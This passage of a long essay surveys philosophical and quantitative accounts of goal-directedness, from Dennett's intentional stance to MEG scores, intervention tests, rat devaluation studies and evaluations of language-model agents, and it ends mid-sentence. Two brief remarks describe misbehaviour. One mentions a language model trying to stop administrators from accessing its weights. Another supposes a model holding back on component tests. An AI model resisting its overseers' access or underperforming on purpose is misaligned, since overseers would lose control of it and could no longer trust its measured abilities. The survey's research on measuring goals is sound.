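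The lectern causes a different problem, because its desire to stay where it is counts as a real pattern by Dennett's definition. A record of its position every second for an hour has 3,600 entries, and "it wants to stay where it is" is far shorter. But "it stays where it is" is shorter still, so to exclude the lectern we have to compare the description that mentions a goal with the best one that doesn't, and not only with the raw record. Researchers have since proposed numerical versions of this comparison.

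Two different patterns can also be real in the same data. Dennett imagines that Brown and Jones each have a theory of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. Both theories predict her well, and each man treats his occasional failures as noise. Sometimes their predictions differ and one man is right, but over the years neither does better, and neither can find anything in his mistakes that would improve his theory. Dennett concludes that no deeper fact makes one theory the true description of what Ella believes and wants.

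Dennett had earlier called such radical disagreements negligible in practice for people, citing McCarthy's comparison with coded messages, which are less likely to have two unrelated solutions the longer they are. Smaller gaps are more common. Dennett thought that when someone holds contradictory beliefs or deceives himself, there may be no fact about exactly what he believes and wants, although the gap itself is an objective fact. The man who goes out for milk and comes home with sweets may be such a case. If so, his values could be well defined for milk but not for sweets.

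### Whether a thermostat only behaves as if it had a goal

Many people feel that a thermostat only behaves as if it wanted something, even if attributing a goal to it predicts its behavior well. The philosopher Fred Dretske defended this view. He pointed out that a vending machine responds to the size and shape of coins, so their value as money doesn't explain why it releases a drink. He held that a system has real beliefs and goals only if the meaning of its internal states helps explain what it does.

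Inside a traditional thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a switch. An engineer connected the strip to the switch because its bending indicates the temperature, so the purpose belongs to the engineer. Dretske thought animals that learn are different. Suppose a bird eats a butterfly, becomes sick, and afterwards avoids butterflies with the same markings. A state in the bird's brain that registers those markings now controls what the bird does, and it acquired that role through the bird's own learning, because of what it indicated. By the same reasoning, a program that learns by trial and error could have goals, while one that follows its programmers' rules could not.

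Dennett answers that our own purposes also come from a kind of designer, since natural selection shaped what we want. Dretske can accept this and still say that only learning gives an individual reasons of its own. But if an engineer copies the trained program onto a second machine, the two will behave identically, although only the first learned anything. Dretske would have to either deny that the copy has goals or count the original's history as the copy's own. His choice makes no difference to someone predicting what the copy will do.

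In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1993) gave a reason to exclude the thermostat that doesn't depend on its history. His *unity condition* lets us explain behaviour by a goal only if the goal brings together episodes that would otherwise have nothing distinctive in common. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and draws them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. A single link between stimulus and response covers everything it does, so we shouldn't say that it thinks it can get food. An animal that hunts rabbits by sight, smell and sound, and that stalks, chases or digs as the situation requires, meets the condition. Its actions have in common that they are likely to get it food, and knowing this lets us predict that it will go after a rabbit somehow.

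Bennett says in *Folk-Psychological Explanations* that a single mechanism explains everything a thermostat does that we might explain by a goal. He allows that systems can meet his condition for attributing goals to different degrees, but some may not meet it at all. The thermostat's single mechanism seems a better reason than Dretske's for treating it differently from the chess computer, whose moves often have little in common except that they help it win. But it is hard to say what counts as one mechanism, since the chess program is also a single mechanism if we describe it at enough length.

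### Whether agency depends on a frame of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can avoid choices of this kind. By agency they mean a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A system has agency only if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to what it encounters in pursuit of that goal.
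2. To decide whether a system meets any of these conditions, we need some prior commitment, such as where to draw the boundary or what counts as a meaningful goal.
3. The choice of these commitments is arbitrary.
4. So whether a system has agency depends on an arbitrary set of commitments, which they call a reference frame.

They support the second premise condition by condition. When a person uses a stick, we can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Whether something is the source of its actions depends on which variables we include in a causal model. A program that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive if any change in its output counts as adapting, but not if adapting means changing the rule it follows.

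For goals, they give examples much like the pen. We could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° has the goal of setting it to 20°, and that a rock has the goal of rolling down the hill, or of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock. We need a principle to separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones. Candidates include Occam's razor and Dennett's proposal to ask how useful the goal is as an explanation. Abel and colleagues conclude that for nearly all systems, whether the system is meaningfully goal-directed depends on "a reference point whose choice is arbitrary".

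They are right that we need a principle, but it doesn't follow that any principle will do. To show that the choice matters for a particular system, they would need two defensible principles that disagree about it. It is hard to think of such a pair for the stone or the chess computer. They describe their argument as purely philosophical, without a proof or a formal definition of a frame. They leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest that the choice might be based on predictive or explanatory power. If it is, anyone whose purpose is prediction has a reason to prefer some frames to others, and the third premise is too strong.

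Velocity depends on a frame of reference too, but that doesn't make it arbitrary. If a train travels at 30 metres per second and a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second relative to the train, she moves at 31 metres per second relative to the track. Once we choose a frame, we can measure her velocity and convert it to the other frame by adding or subtracting 30. We also make the same prediction in either frame about whether she will bump into the door.

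Whether mentioning a goal helps prediction is a factual question once we state who is predicting, what they know, which other descriptions they could use and how much error they will accept. The tenant and the engineer can both be right about the thermostat because they differ in these respects. Some answers hardly depend on these details. For example, attributing a desire to stay put to the lectern doesn't help anyone predict what it will do.

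But there may be no way to convert one attribution into another. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperatures with different numbers. Dennett rejected the comparison because 32°F and 0°C never lead to different forecasts, whereas Brown and Jones sometimes bet against each other about what Ella will do.

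We can convert the rational account of the man who chooses chocolate into the anti-rational one, and both predict exactly the same behavior, just as both frames give the same result for the passenger and the door. But the two accounts have different implications for how his host should treat him, and choosing a frame for measuring velocity has no such consequence.

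## Measuring how much a goal adds to prediction

Researchers have quantified Dennett's condition in at least two ways. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares how well an observer can predict a system with and without attributing a goal to it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) compares predictions based on a goal with random guessing. The two comparisons can give different results for an object such as a lectern, whose behaviour is far from random but which we can predict without mentioning a goal.

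### Agents against devices

For Orseau and colleagues, an *agent* is a system that an observer describes by a goal, assuming that it usually takes the best action for that goal. A *device* is a system she describes directly by how its outputs depend on its inputs. She doesn't know in advance which agent or which device she might be watching. She therefore averages the predictions of all the agents on one list, and separately those of all the devices on another. Each average, or mixture, gives a probability to what the system did. If we call these probabilities A and D, and she starts by thinking that agents and devices are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

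P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a small maze containing four coloured balloons. The agents on their list have four possible goals, one for each balloon. A device reacts only to its last move and what is in the cell ahead (a wall, a balloon of some colour, or nothing). With 24 such contexts and four possible moves in each, there are about 280 trillion devices, before allowing for random errors.

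The observer learns how a device behaves as she watches it. The first time a context occurs, she gives each move a probability of 1/4. If the system moves up, she gives "up" a probability of 2/5 the next time that context occurs, then 3/6, and so on. Six identical responses to one context therefore have a probability of 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × 4/7 × 5/8 × 6/9, or 1 in 84. For an agent, she already knows the best moves for each goal and only has to learn how reliably the system makes them. If there is a single best move at every step and the system always makes it, she gives that move a probability of 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4. After T perfect moves the product is 1/(T + 1), which she multiplies by 1/4 because there are four possible goals.

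Each result is a negative log likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a mixture gave to the whole path. Lower numbers are better, and a difference of 1 multiplies the odds in favor of the better mixture by about 2.7.

| What the system did | Device | Agent | Odds, starting from even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Over 250 million to 1 for a device |
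| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 944 to 1 for an agent |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 | About 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | About 12 to 1 for a device |

In the second row the difference is 6.85, and e^6.85 is about 944. If we start from even odds, the probability that the system is an agent is therefore 944/945, or 99.9 per cent. Someone who initially thought that only one system in a thousand is an agent would put the probability at just under 50 per cent.

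The 18.01 in the first row seems to be a small misprint for 18.08. A tight circle involves only four contexts. Over 25 steps, three of them come up six times and one comes up seven times, which gives 18.08. That figure also agrees with the probability that Orseau and colleagues report for an agent in this case. The correction doesn't change the conclusion.

In the row for random movement, the system has a 92 per cent chance of being a device only because Orseau and colleagues allow no third possibility. Neither description fits it well, since an observer who gave each move a one-in-four chance would score 138.6 over 100 steps, which beats both mixtures.

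Orseau and colleagues also tested a system that headed for one balloon, then turned away and went to another. The device mixture scored 64.49 (lower is better), while a mixture of agents that each keep the same goal throughout scored 92.14, so the odds were about a trillion to one in favour of a device. They then allowed agents to change goals, with a probability of switching that falls over time. The agent score improved to 30.30, and the odds became about 700 trillion to one in favour of an agent. The odds reversed, even though the path was the same, because the observer now considered agents that change their minds, as people do.

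The list of devices matters just as much. Suppose a system has taken twenty steps to the right along an empty corridor, with one balloon ahead of it and the other three behind. The formulas above give this path a probability of 1 in 84 under the agent mixture and 1 in 1,771 under the device mixture, so the odds are 21 to 1 that the system is an agent. But a ball rolling along the corridor would take the same path. An observer who knew about balls would give more weight to devices that keep moving in the same direction, and might reach the opposite conclusion. Orseau and colleagues accept that the probability is subjective in this way.

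In principle, the observer could put every computable device and every computable goal on her lists, and halve the weight for each extra bit of description. The pen's table of utilities would have no advantage, because it takes at least as many bits to write down as the pen's behaviour. But some devices on the list would be programs that calculate the best move for a goal, so calling a system an agent could never save more bits than the length of a program that does such calculations. Orseau and colleagues suggest counting running time as well as length, since planning is slow. They warn that if planning time is then counted for devices but not for agents, everything may look like an agent, and they propose an extra penalty on complicated goals to compensate.

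### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues start with a candidate utility function and measure how well it predicts what a system does. A utility function doesn't tell us how competent the system is, so they consider every average level of utility that it could achieve. For each level, they take the most random policy that achieves it, where entropy measures randomness. These policies assume nothing about the system except how well it does. The score is

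MEG = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(action | situation) − log(1/n) ) ]

where π′ ranges over these most random policies, n is the number of available actions, the sum runs over the system's decisions, and E is the average over what the system really does. In words, we find the policy on the list that predicts the system best, and subtract the accuracy of guessing at random.

Their example is a mouse that finds cheese on its left or its right, equally often, and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best predictor on the list also goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Its average log accuracy is

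0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

Guessing at random scores ln 0.5, or −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese is perfectly predictable, with a log accuracy of 0, so its MEG is 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

We can read these numbers as evidence. If a mouse gets the cheese in eight trials out of ten, the hypothesis that it gets the cheese 80 per cent of the time beats the hypothesis that it chooses at random by about 7 to 1. If it gets the cheese in all ten trials, the hypothesis that it always does so beats chance by 1,024 to 1. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions because each decision can add evidence.

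A goal that the system cannot affect always scores zero. Suppose we predict the mouse's turns by assuming it wants rain tomorrow. Every policy gives the same chance of rain, so the most random policy that achieves this chance turns left or right with equal probability. That is the only policy on the list, and it predicts no better than guessing.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always runs towards it. The list includes policies for every level of success, down to the worst possible, so one of them always goes the wrong way and predicts this mouse perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues defend the result as a measure of how unlikely the system's performance is to be an accident. They note that one could instead give a negative score to any system that does worse than chance. The fleeing mouse would then score −0.69 for wanting cheese and 0.69 for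 wanting to avoid it. This is the sensible reading, but it relies on the same normative assumption that excludes the anti-rational man who hates chocolate.

For a given utility function, the score depends only on how much utility the system achieves on average. Suppose a mouse always gets the cheese when the cheese is on the left, but only 60 per cent of the time when it is on the right. The mouse succeeds 80 per cent of the time overall, so its MEG is again 0.19, although we could predict its behaviour much better by mentioning which side the cheese is on. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) describes agents that try to keep as many paths open as they can. They can perform as well as agents that maximise reward, but they behave in much more varied ways. If one agent of each kind collected equal reward, both would get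 the same MEG for that reward.

### Choosing what the goal may be about

Often we don't know which utility function to test. In that case, MacDermott and colleagues choose some *target variables*, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and take the highest score that any utility function of those variables gets. If the target variables are the system's own actions, and the utility function can also depend on the situation, every deterministic system gets the maximum score.

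The pen in the earlier table, for example, leaves a mark in one of four situations. If its utility can depend on the number of clicks, on whether someone draws it across the page and on whether it leaves a mark, the table of ones and zeros predicts the pen's behaviour perfectly, and the pen scores 0.69 per turn. If its utility can depend only on whether there is a mark, the best prediction is a 25 per cent chance of a mark in every situation. When the four situations are equally common, the score falls to 0.13, which reflects only that the pen usually leaves no mark. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend leaving a system's actions out of the target, and say it would not be very insightful to measure how far a language model is directed towards the text it produces.

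The lectern is still a problem when we exclude actions. Suppose we model it as choosing, every second, whether to stay or leave, and make its position the target. It always stays, so it gets the maximum score for wanting to be where it is. Orseau and colleagues' comparison can avoid this, since "stays where it is" would be one of the devices. A high MEG is therefore weaker evidence of a goal unless we have also ruled out a simple mechanical description.

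Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, exclude contrived goals in another way. They compare how often a given policy would be optimal for randomly sampled reward functions with how often it would be optimal for *sparse* ones, which reward only a few transitions and stand in for simple goals. A policy scores highly if it is optimal more often for the sparse functions. Sparseness is only a rough substitute for simplicity, since a goal such as "visit every room once" is easy to state but rewards many transitions.

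### Rajcic and Søgaard's objections

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their examples are about mice in odd situations, but they are concerned with questions such as whether a language model is trying to stop administrators from accessing its weights.

In Rajcic and Søgaard's first example, there is no cheese in the maze. Every route is equally good for getting cheese, so wandering at random is as good as any other strategy, and they argue that any system would count as directed towards anything outside its influence. But MEG is zero here, for the same reason as in the rain example. They concede this in a footnote, and reply that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get, so all behaviours are equally directed towards the cheese. The behaviours are equal only in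 that none of them provides evidence of goal-directedness. A more serious problem is that a hungry mouse searching an empty maze also scores zero, although it may want cheese very much. MacDermott and colleagues say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. To find out whether this mouse is directed towards cheese, we would have to put some in the maze.

Another example replaces the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard think the answer depends on how we set up the model, because the mouse's choices might lead to different states with the same utility. MacDermott and colleagues' theorem about goals a system can't affect may not cover this case, since the mouse's moves do have effects. But their definition still gives a score of zero, because all policies have the same utility and the most random one is a coin toss.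 If we assume the mouse prefers to be swallowed later, its moves can affect its utility and the score can be positive. This difference in scores isn't a flaw in the measure, because we have changed the hypothesis about what the mouse wants.

They also object that goals can be more or less specific. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, or any cheese, or to stop being hungry, or to have cheese now and eat it later. MEG can separate some of these. If the maze sometimes contains cheddar and sometimes brie, and the mouse goes only for cheddar, the goal of getting cheddar will predict its behavior better than the goal of getting cheese. In an experiment, MacDermott and colleagues gave a simulated agent the task of reaching any square in a goal region while avoiding a cliff. When they enlarged the region from one square to four, the score for the assigned goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9,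 because a larger region is easier to reach. But the highest score they found for any utility function stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always went for the nearest squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behavior better.

If the maze contains only cheddar, "get cheese" and "get cheddar" predict the mouse's behaviour equally well. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) distinguishes the form of a goal from its meaning, as linguists do with sentences, and treats two utility functions as meaning the same if they rank everything in the same order. By this standard, the two goals mean the same thing in a maze that never contains any other cheese, but different things in a shop that sells other cheeses. So the mouse's behaviour in the maze may not settle which goal it has, but the question is still meaningful.

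Ties are harder to break when one goal is the only route to another. Suppose the mouse's moves affect its hunger only through whether it eats the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in such cases the intermediate step scores at least as high as its consequence, so MEG can never give wanting to stop being hungry a higher score than wanting to eat. In people, this is the distinction between what they value for its own sake and what they value as a means, which matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to offer them a better means.

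Restricting the form a goal can take can also exclude the right answer. Abel and Ho review a proof that some sets of acceptable policies correspond to no reward function that depends only on the current state. Similarly, suppose a mouse passes two junctions and wants to turn the same way at both. If we add up a reward for each turn, the two policies it likes (left-left and right-right) together have the same total as the two it dislikes (left-right and right-left), so the two it likes can't both score higher than both of the others. An observer who considers only rewards of this kind and sees the mouse turn left twice will conclude that it likes turning left.

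In Rajcic and Søgaard's last example, two mice can see each other and are after the same cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other does, so the causal diagram contains a loop, which MacDermott and colleagues' definition doesn't allow. The loop arises partly because each mouse sees the choice the other is making at the same moment. If each sees only the other's previous move, we can draw the diagram step by step without a loop. We can then treat one mouse's policy as part of the other's environment and calculate a score as before.

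This reply covers only part of the example. A mouse that moves away from the cheese may be bluffing, or it may have a poor sense of smell. To predict what a clever mouse will do next, we have to know what it thinks the other mouse thinks, and the calculation grows very quickly with each extra layer of this reasoning. MEG doesn't solve this problem, and it is the objection that matters most for AI systems that deal with people and with one another.

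Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes only how well a system fits the model someone uses to observe it. They are right that the score depends on the choice of variables, but that doesn't make it arbitrary. A train's velocity depends on the choice of reference frame in the same way. If two people disagree about what the mouse's goal is, they can test whose answer better predicts its behavior in another maze.

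### Separating goals from abilities and beliefs

A mouse that gets the cheese 80 per cent of the time may be half-hearted, or it may be trying as hard as it can with a poor sense of smell. MEG gives both the same score. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that measures of this kind confuse wanting a goal with being able to reach it. They define goal-directedness as

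(actual performance − random performance) / (best performance with the system's abilities − random performance)

If finding the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1, this mouse averages 0.6 and a random one averages 0. If its nose always points the right way, the best it could average is 1, so its score is 0.6. If its nose is right only 80 per cent of the time, the best it could average is 0.6, so its score is 1. A mouse that does worse than chance, such as the one that runs away, gets a negative score. But where there is no cheese, or only a black hole, every policy performs equally well and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

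In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues estimated the abilities of language models by testing them separately on parts of a larger task. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and could take repeated, imprecise measurements of each block's height. The models were often good at estimating a block's height when that was the whole task, but took too few measurements when it was the first step in building a tower. Most of them did not fully use their abilities. The method assumes that a model does its best on the separate parts. If it holds back there too, it will look less able and more goal-directed than it is.

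Beliefs raise a similar problem, because a mouse with a wrong map may go the wrong way while wanting the cheese just as much. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a language model that had to find its way to a goal square. They trained a second program to reconstruct the model's map of its own position, the goal and the walls from the model's internal activity. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real map were optimal on the reconstructed one.

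This suggests that many of the mistakes came from a wrong map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. But some of the matches will be due to chance, since there are only four moves and often more than one is optimal. Across all moves, the model's choices also fitted the real map slightly better on average than the reconstructed one, so part of the error may come from the reconstruction.

The model also seemed drawn to a useless key. Some of the mazes Arghal and colleagues used contained a key but no door. The model picked up the key in 17 per cent of its attempts, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves were towards it. An observer who considered only the goal square as a possible goal would have counted these moves as noise.

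Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, used the same model's choices to infer what it wanted, instead of assuming that it wanted to reach the goal. They estimated a value for each state from the model's internal activity, supposing, as in the mouse example, that the model is more likely to choose moves that lead to more valuable states. They then used these values to predict moves that they had left out of the estimate. When the model had to answer immediately, 29.2 per cent of the predictions were right, barely better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four moves. After the model had reasoned about the problem, 45.2 per cent were right.

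Even then, beliefs and values don't account for everything the model does. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which it correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into the wall anyway. It could have wanted to hit the wall, it could have disbelieved its own report, or something could have gone wrong between its beliefs and its choice. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, notes that we cannot recover both a goal and a model of the world from behaviour without further assumptions.

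## Testing for goals by changing the situation and by looking inside

A goal can fit everything a system has done but stop fitting as soon as someone changes the system's surroundings. Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) describes a robot that moves forward a fixed distance, sweeps the area with its camera, and fires a laser at anything that looks blue enough. People watching it would say it wants to reduce the amount of blue in the world.

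Suppose the robot enters a room where a grey projector is casting a blue hologram. Every time it comes in, it shoots the hologram, which has no effect, and ignores the projector. If it wanted less blue, it should destroy the projector. Perhaps it doesn't know how holograms work, so Alexander gives it human-level intelligence in a separate module and teaches it about projectors. It still shoots the hologram, because the program that fires the laser doesn't use the module's information. Alexander then covers the camera with a lens that makes blue things look yellow and yellow things look blue. The robot does nothing to stop him, and from then on it shoots yellow things.

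We could still claim that the robot has a goal by saying that it wants to shoot whatever its camera registers as blue. That fits all the evidence but only restates the program. Alexander compares this kind of fix to overfitting a curve, and concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". If anyone had the goal of reducing blue, it was whoever ordered the robot, such as a surgeon who had dyed cancer cells blue. The robot's intelligent module would also mistakenly conclude that the robot was trying to rid the world of blue if it could learn about the robot only by watching its behavior.

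A commenter gave a more exact diagnosis, which was that the robot's decisions don't depend on what those decisions will bring about.

### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns a similar idea into a formal definition: agents are systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that exactly fits a pipe blocks the water as well as anything could, but it isn't an agent, because it wouldn't have been bigger if the pipe had been wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

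Their main example is a mouse standing on ice between two squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75, and otherwise slips the other way. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Suppose we now put the cheese on the left nine times out of ten. The figures swap, and the mouse should choose left. It should also choose left if we leave the cheese alone but change the ice so that it slips the wrong way three times out of four. A mouse that learns of either change and switches to the left passes the test. A mouse that always chooses right fails, although the two mice behaved identically before we changed anything.

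No measure based only on the original behaviour could distinguish these mice. Kenton and colleagues make this objection to Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices, which uses only what a system actually does and so might count the rock as an agent.

The test can also separate ends from means. Suppose the cheese now turns up at random, regardless of where the mouse goes. If the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. The same method could separate a mouse that wants to eat from one that wants to stop being hungry, which MacDermott and colleagues' score could not do. We would give both mice cheese that doesn't fill them up, let them learn this, and see which one still follows the cheese when we move it.

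Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies every decision and every goal correctly, but only under strong assumptions. One is that agents learn of each change and always respond in the way that best serves their goals. This is another normative assumption, and it excludes an anti-rational mouse that hates cheese, though that mouse would switch sides exactly when the cheese-loving mouse did. The test therefore doesn't help with the complaint that attributions of goals are not unique, though it does help with the complaint that they are empty, since the rock and the pen fail it. MacDermott and colleagues add that someone has to label by hand which variables describe events and which describe the rules behind them, and that the test gives only a yes or a no.

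A thermostat fails this test. Suppose someone converts the heater it controls into a cooler. When the room drops to 17°, the thermostat switches the machine on and leaves it running as the room gets colder. An engineer who had known about the conversion would have wired the switch the other way round. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They say the same about most programs trained by reinforcement learning, because training in a changed environment would have produced a different policy, while the finished program doesn't adapt.

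They admit that considering how a system was made may seem inconvenient, but they think it reveals an important fact about simple agents, which often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. The difficulty is that the pen also passes the test if we include its manufacturer, who would change the ink if it stopped marking paper. That is a good reason to say that the manufacturer wants pens to write, but it gives us no reason to say that the pen wants to.

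Finished programs also differ in how much they can learn about a change. Kenton and colleagues point out that people are easy to test because we can tell them what their actions will now do. We can also tell a language model, so it might adapt within a conversation even if its weights are fixed, which a thermostat could not do.

### Spoiling the reward

Psychologists had been running a similar test on animals for decades. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind regardless of what they did. They then taught the experimental group to dislike the food earned by pressing the lever, and the control group to dislike the other food. Finally, they let the rats press the lever again, but pressing no longer produced anything.

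This last step stops the rats from learning by experience that the lever now brings food they dislike. If a rat presses simply because it sees a lever, it should press as much as before. But if it presses to get the food, and can combine what it knows about the lever with what it has since learned about the food, it should press less.

In both of Adams and Dickinson's experiments, the rats that disliked the lever's food pressed less than the control group. The control group had also learned to dislike a food, but a different one, so the unpleasant experience alone can't explain the difference. They checked afterwards that the two aversions were about equally strong. The mouse on the ice may need many trials to adapt, but these rats changed their behaviour without practising in the new situation. This is better evidence that something in them represented that pressing the lever produced the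 food.

Longer training can remove this sensitivity. In a later study, Adams found that rats that had made 100 rewarded presses cut back after he spoiled the food, while rats that had made 500 did not. Psychologists call behaviour that persists in this way a habit. How soon it develops depends on the procedure. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* reports experiments in which the lever appeared at the start of each trial. The researchers let 13 rats eat their fill of the reward before testing them. The rats were sensitive to this after one session of training but soon became insensitive. So a rat can press a lever to get food one week and out of habit the next, although the press looks the same.

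It has been much harder to show this change in people. Tricomi and colleagues reported success in 2009. Their participants pressed keys for M&M's or Fritos, for either one day or three, and then ate one of the snacks until they were tired of it. Those with one day of training then pressed less for that snack, while those with three days kept pressing. But de Wit and colleagues (2018) reported in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* five failed attempts to produce habits through longer training, including attempts to repeat Tricomi's result. Two other teams couldn't repeat that result either.

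Those two teams noticed that most people in both groups kept pressing, and suggested that one day might be enough to form a habit. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler explanation, that many participants still wanted the snack. They knew that nobody would make them eat it straight away, so they could have been earning it for later. Others may have pressed out of boredom. To avoid this problem, the researchers used money and turned one of the two rewards into a loss. Among 107 students, three days of training produced no more habits than one day did, and most people in both groups adjusted. Those who didn't were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions. When the researchers reanalysed the two earlier data sets, they again found that people seemed more habitual where the method had done less to reduce the food's appeal.

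Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023), in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, had more success outside the laboratory. They gave 133 people a phone app in which they could look for gold, worth real money, whenever they liked. Each visit cost one unit of gold and about one visit in three found 15 units, so a visit gained four units on average. On one day the app announced that the warehouse was full. Any more gold was then worthless, and each visit simply lost one unit. This happened on the third day for one group and on the tenth for two others, one of which had seen extra messages in the first week saying that the warehouse was half full. We can work out the typical number of visits from their statistical model:

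| Length of training | Visits on the day before | Visits with the warehouse full | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 43 | 5 | 88% |
| Long | 30 | 7 | 77% |
| Long, with extra messages | 19 | 5 | 72% |

The percentages fell less after long training than after short training, and the differences were statistically significant. But the groups made almost the same number of pointless visits and differed mainly in how often they had visited the day before. A separate score for how far each person adapted averaged 0.47 after short training and 0.45 after long training, which is no real difference. I think this is weak evidence that the longer training created habits.

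Researchers can also look for habits by changing what the action does, as in the test with the ice, so that pressing a key now prevents the reward. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) used this method and found no sign that people had shifted from goals to habits either.

The dispute over the snacks shows that a pass is easier to interpret than a failure. A rat that stops pressing when we spoil the food was probably pressing for the food. A person who carries on may have no goal, or may have one that we didn't think of spoiling. We could test the man who goes out for milk and comes home with sweets by first giving him sweets until he doesn't want any more. If he still buys them, he may be acting out of habit, which tells us little about what he wants, or he may be stocking up for tomorrow.

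### Predicting consequences and looking up answers

All of these tests look only at the system's behavior. One commenter in the discussion of the pen proposed looking at how the system works inside, and held that a reward function applies when a system predicts the consequences of its actions and picks the best action. A rat that represents the food as a result of pressing seems to do something like this, but the blue-minimizing robot does not.

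But a robot could have this machinery and still be fooled by a hologram. In the comments on Alexander's post, Wei Dai imagined a robot that behaves exactly like the original. This robot represents the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will turn another colour, and assigns negative utility to blue cells. It therefore has a utility function by the pen commenter's standard, but it still ignores the projector because its grid cannot represent one.

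Dai asked what this robot actually wants, given that the world isn't a grid of coloured cells. One reply was that it wants to take whichever action its own model predicts will leave the fewest blue cells, and that this rule probably doesn't correspond to any coherent utility function over the real world. That seems right to me. We can find a definite goal inside a system without being able to say what the goal would mean outside the system's model of the world. An engineer who wanted to help this robot would have to decide how to translate its goal into real-world terms.

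The philosopher Ned Block described the opposite case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). In his example, programmers list every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side always replies sensibly. Their machine looks up the conversation so far and types the next reply from the list. It would talk as well as an intelligent person, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking.

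We can build the same kind of machine for goals. Suppose we record a chess program's move in every possible position and give the list to a second machine. The two play identically, so we can predict both equally well with Dennett's intentional stance, but only the first compares possible futures. If we announce that the player who gets checkmated now wins, the first program will play differently, provided it can take in the new rule, and the second machine won't. But a longer list could include the right moves for the new rule, and for every other rule we might announce. A machine with a long enough list can therefore pass any test that relies on behaviour, including behaviour after a change.

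Nobody could build such a list for ordinary life. If a person talking to Block's machine makes 30 remarks, and chooses each from only 1,000 sentences, there are 10⁹⁰ possible conversations, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. So when a real system copes well with many changes that nobody prepared it for, we have good evidence that it isn't using a list. Block's example shows that goals and behaviour are different things, but it doesn't give us much reason to doubt that a chess program or a person has goals. If we did find such a machine, we would want to know who had filled in its list and what they had been trying to achieve.

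### Whether internal states can be read as beliefs

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, test the mechanism directly. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of someone acting on incomplete information to collect as much reward as possible. Biehl and Virgo assume we know exactly how a machine's inputs change its internal state and how that state determines its output. We then propose a reward function, an imaginary world with a hidden feature, and a dictionary that matches each internal state to a belief about that feature.

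The proposal must pass two checks. Whenever the machine receives an input, it must move to a state that stands for the belief Bayes' rule would produce, and its output must always be the best action for someone who holds that belief and wants that reward.

Their example comes from a problem that Edward Sondik studied in 1978. The machine's internal state is a number m between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that a hidden feature is in condition 1 and not in condition 2. Suppose m is 0. The machine takes action 1, after which both conditions are equally likely in the imaginary world. It then receives an input that occurs 20 per cent of the time in condition 1 and 60 per cent of the time in condition 2. Bayes' rule gives

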